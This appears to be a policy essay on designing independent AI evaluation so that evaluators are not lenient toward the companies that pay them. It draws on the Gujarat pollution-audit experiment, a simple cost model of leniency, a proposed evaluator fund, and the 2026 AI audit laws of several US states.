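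Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and that the difference predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

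In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. An agency was then paid even if the bank disliked its grade, but the bank could still choose a different agency for its next deal.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of many industrial plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

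The system had safeguards that would reassure many AI buyers. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could keep a client for at most three years running. The regulator could decertify auditors for false reports.

These rules did not work. Most plants in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time), so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

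Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
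3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

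Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

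Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it).

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once. Under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the improvement can't be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

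About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

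The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or ordered their electricity cut off. It rarely did either for small violations. A truthful AI evaluation may likewise change little unless buyers or regulators act on it.

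### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The experiment shows that random assignment, central payment and back-checks worked in combination. Every plant in the new system got all three from the start, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each part separately.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but when the bonuses began in the second year, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. The bonuses are the obvious explanation, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

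The evidence on back-checks is tentative. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

There is no separate evidence on the effects of assignment or central payment, so the Gujarat study does not prove that a scheme would succeed if the government assigned evaluators but never checked their work. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

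### When leniency pays

An evaluator gains financially from leniency when

V > pD

where V is the value of the repeat business that leniency protects, p is the chance of being caught and D is the penalty, including any future work the evaluator would lose.

Suppose an evaluator earns $50,000 a year in profit from a client it could keep for four years, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. V is then half of $200,000, or $100,000. If the evaluator has a 5 percent chance of being caught and would lose $400,000 if it were, pD is only $20,000.

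Gujarat's auditors could also save money by skipping measurements. If an evaluator saves c by avoiding work, the condition becomes V + c > pD. The table assumes that c is $30,000, that assignment by an outside body reduces V to zero, and that back-checks cover one evaluation in five and always detect leniency. Those checks raise p from the original 5 percent to 24 percent.

| Reform | Gain from leniency (V + c) | Expected penalty (pD) | Does leniency pay? |
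|---|---|---|---|
| None | $130,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Penalty doubled | $130,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Outside assignment only | $30,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Back-checks only | $130,000 | $96,000 | Yes |
| Outside assignment and back-checks | $30,000 | $96,000 | No |

Assigning the evaluator removes the client's influence, but the evaluator can still collect the fee and do a poor job. If back-checks are the only measure, leniency becomes riskier but is still rewarded. In this example, honesty is profitable for the evaluator only when both measures are used.

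Gujarat's other reforms mainly affected D. Good pay gave auditors more to lose if the regulator removed their certification, and those whose readings often failed to match the back-checks earned a third less per audit than the most accurate auditors.

The evaluator's gain from leniency, V, can also rise again through other business. If the company offers its assigned evaluator a consulting contract worth $70,000 in profit, V rises to $100,000 and exceeds the expected penalty. Kalkar and colleagues therefore say evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate.

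### A fund for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which governments would license or designate to verify AI systems against set criteria. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund. The fund's administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each product, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from guaranteed funding.

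| | Gujarat | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Administrator, by rotation or competition among qualified bidders |
| Source of the money | Pool raised for the study | Compulsory fees from companies |
| Payment | Flat fee, later adjusted for accuracy | Agreed sum, paid as the evaluator completes each stage |
| Checks | Random 20% of readings | Reserve for repeat evaluations, plus inspections |

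Under this proposal, a company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but it couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, investigating incidents and retesting products. Neither the original evaluator nor the companies that paid into the fund could veto that work.

A firm that is good at testing medical software may know little about insurance, so competitive bidding has an advantage over random assignment: the administrator can choose a firm with the right expertise. But bidding also gives the administrator more discretion, and evaluators could try to please the administrator instead of the company. Random selection among the firms that meet a high standard would reduce that risk.

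Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures, because that could encourage false alarms. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose results agreed with an independent measurement. An AI fund could similarly reward evaluators for results that someone else can repeat.

The inspections are modeled on those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies and is funded mostly by fees those companies must pay. The body overseeing IVOs would examine some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could order new tests at the evaluator's expense, pause its assignments or revoke its status.

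*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Inspecting auditors without also assigning them to companies would raise p and D but would not change V. Listed companies still choose their own auditors, even though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation when Congress was considering reform.

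Drug regulation provides a precedent for making companies pay for a review without letting them choose the reviewer. Since 1992, drug makers have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. But the FDA is a government agency, so this precedent doesn't show that a fund can manage competing private evaluators.

### What a back-check needs

Gujarat's back-checkers measured known pollutants with standard equipment and compared the readings with a legal limit. Much of AI evaluation has no agreed measurement or limit of this kind. Epic and its critics counted sepsis differently, and Changi Airport's testers had no accepted threshold for a safe chatbot.

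If the back-checks in the earlier example exposed leniency only one time in ten, p would fall from 24 to about 7 percent, and the expected penalty would fall to $27,600. It would again be profitable for an auditor to skip the work, even if an outside party assigned the auditor.

But some AI results are easier to check than pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while an evaluator can save every input, answer and grade. Suppose the claims agent makes a serious mistake on 32 of 800 claims, and a lenient evaluator reports only 16. A back-checker who regrades 200 of the 800 claims, chosen at random, has about a 1 percent chance of missing all 16 unreported mistakes.

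Testing the agent on 200 new claims would be much less reliable because the results would vary by chance. A back-checker that accepted a 5 percent risk of wrongly accusing an honest evaluator would catch this lenient one only about 55 percent of the time. A fund should therefore pay for regrading as well as new tests, and require evaluators to keep complete records.

Regrading works only if people can agree on the right answer. Two adjusters can usually agree on whether an agent read the correct wage from a form, but two competent teams might disagree about whether a language model would deceive its users. Penalising evaluators whenever a second team disagreed could push them towards the conventional opinion.

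An evaluator can also be lenient by choosing an easy test and reporting the result accurately. A back-check that repeated the test would produce the same misleading result. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require evaluators to record their question, methods and product version before testing and to justify any later changes. They would also let an evaluator conclude that there wasn't enough evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

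The Gujarat design is therefore well suited to counting errors on a fixed set of claims and checking whether an evaluator followed its plan. It helps much less with broad judgements about safety until researchers agree on better measures.

### Cost, experts and secrets

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions. An AI evaluation costs far more. At $200 an hour, a test that takes 520 hours, as PwC's did in Singapore, would cost $104,000. Repeating one test in five would add an average of $20,800 per evaluation, though regrading a sample would cost less.

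A shortage of experts may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more wanted to join than the researchers needed. Kalkar and colleagues, however, describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. Suppose five firms can test a claims agent, but two have ties to its builder and a third is busy. The builder can then easily guess which two remain.

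Gujarat's back-checkers also came from a separate group of institutions that never audited the plants in the study. A firm that back-checks AI evaluations might compete with the firm it is checking. It could be unfairly harsh to a rival, or lenient if that rival might later check its work. Universities and government laboratories could do some of the checking if they had enough staff.

Outside assignment also requires a builder to share secrets with a firm it didn't choose. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, confidentiality agreements and controlled environments that restrict copying. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Business buyers would receive the findings relevant to their use of the product, but not the builder's confidential information. These findings would be more useful to the insurer than a short public summary.

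### Who watches the administrator?

An administrator that assigns every evaluation could do more harm than one lenient evaluator if companies influence its choices. They might lobby it to favour friendly evaluators, or keep objecting to strict ones until it stopped assigning them. Some funding models also leave the companies with influence. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

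Kalkar and colleagues would make payments into the fund compulsory and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget. An allocation committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would oversee assignments, and an independent auditor would examine the accounts every year. These protections are sensible, but the committee's members would come from the same small field as the evaluators.

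Publishing every assignment, objection and back-check result would make capture easier to detect. If firms with poor back-check results kept getting the most valuable work, buyers and journalists could see it.

### What the 2026 laws require

None of the four laws that Connecticut, Illinois and California passed in 2026 is known to create a fund like this or assign evaluators to companies.

| Law | Who picks the evaluator? | Does it require an evaluation? | What might a business buyer gain? |
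|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company | No | An official designation to ask for |
| California AB 1405 | The company | No | A registry to check before relying on an auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Apparently the company, from up to five approved IVOs | No | Verification of some complete AI systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes, for large frontier developers | A public summary of an audit of catastrophic risks |

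California's SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Like Cuomo's remedy for credit ratings, this protects the evaluator's current fee, but the evaluator may still want the company to hire it again.

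SB 813 also does not require any company to hire an IVO. Its criteria for IVOs cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and the agency must set procedures for suspending IVOs that fall short. A buyer could eventually require a designated IVO in its contracts, which would help exclude incompetent evaluators. The buyer would still have to find out who chose the IVO and what the evaluator tested.

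California's AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct certain audits, and members of the public can report misconduct, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention that restriction.

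The registry may not cover the tests that buyers need most. SB 813, AB 1405's companion, defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If the registry law uses the same definition, a firm would not have to register to measure how often a claims agent pays the right amount. The registry could also be expensive to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state agency estimated costs of $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 version of the bill.

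Connecticut's law creates a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards it sets, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Because the IVOs would assess whole systems, their results should be more relevant to buyers than tests of a language model alone. Having so few approved evaluators would also make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient one, although a company could presumably still pick the most lenient one approved.

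Verified companies in Connecticut can also get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives builders a reason to take part, but it could work against a buyer, because a builder sued by the insurer over a faulty claims agent might use the verification in its defence. California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant to such a case but not conclusive. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

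Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the four that requires an audit. From January 1, 2028, developers of the most powerful models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The civil penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

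Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. It is unclear whether the ban would exclude a firm like Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for evaluations. A business buyer might learn whether a developer manages catastrophic risks as it promised, but not whether a product built on the model works.

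Two proposals in Congress would require or provide for audits of the most advanced models every six months by licensed IVOs. One, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection could persuade more firms to do the work, but it would also reduce D for a careless evaluator and, without frequent back-checks, make leniency more attractive.

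### How buyers could copy the design

Business buyers can take the choice of evaluator away from a builder without waiting for a law. For example, ten insurers considering the same AI claims agent could pay into a common fund and draw an evaluator at random from several qualified firms. The fund would pay the evaluator a fixed fee and hire another firm to regrade a random quarter of the test claims.

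At the costs used above, even fully repeating one in every five evaluations would bring the average cost to $124,800, or $12,480 for each of the ten insurers. The builder would have to give the tester access, but ten potential customers could demand this more easily than one.

The insurers would share the full report, and each could ask for separate results on its own claims. They would still have to protect claimants' medical records and agree on what counts as a serious mistake. They should settle that definition before anyone sees the agent's answers.
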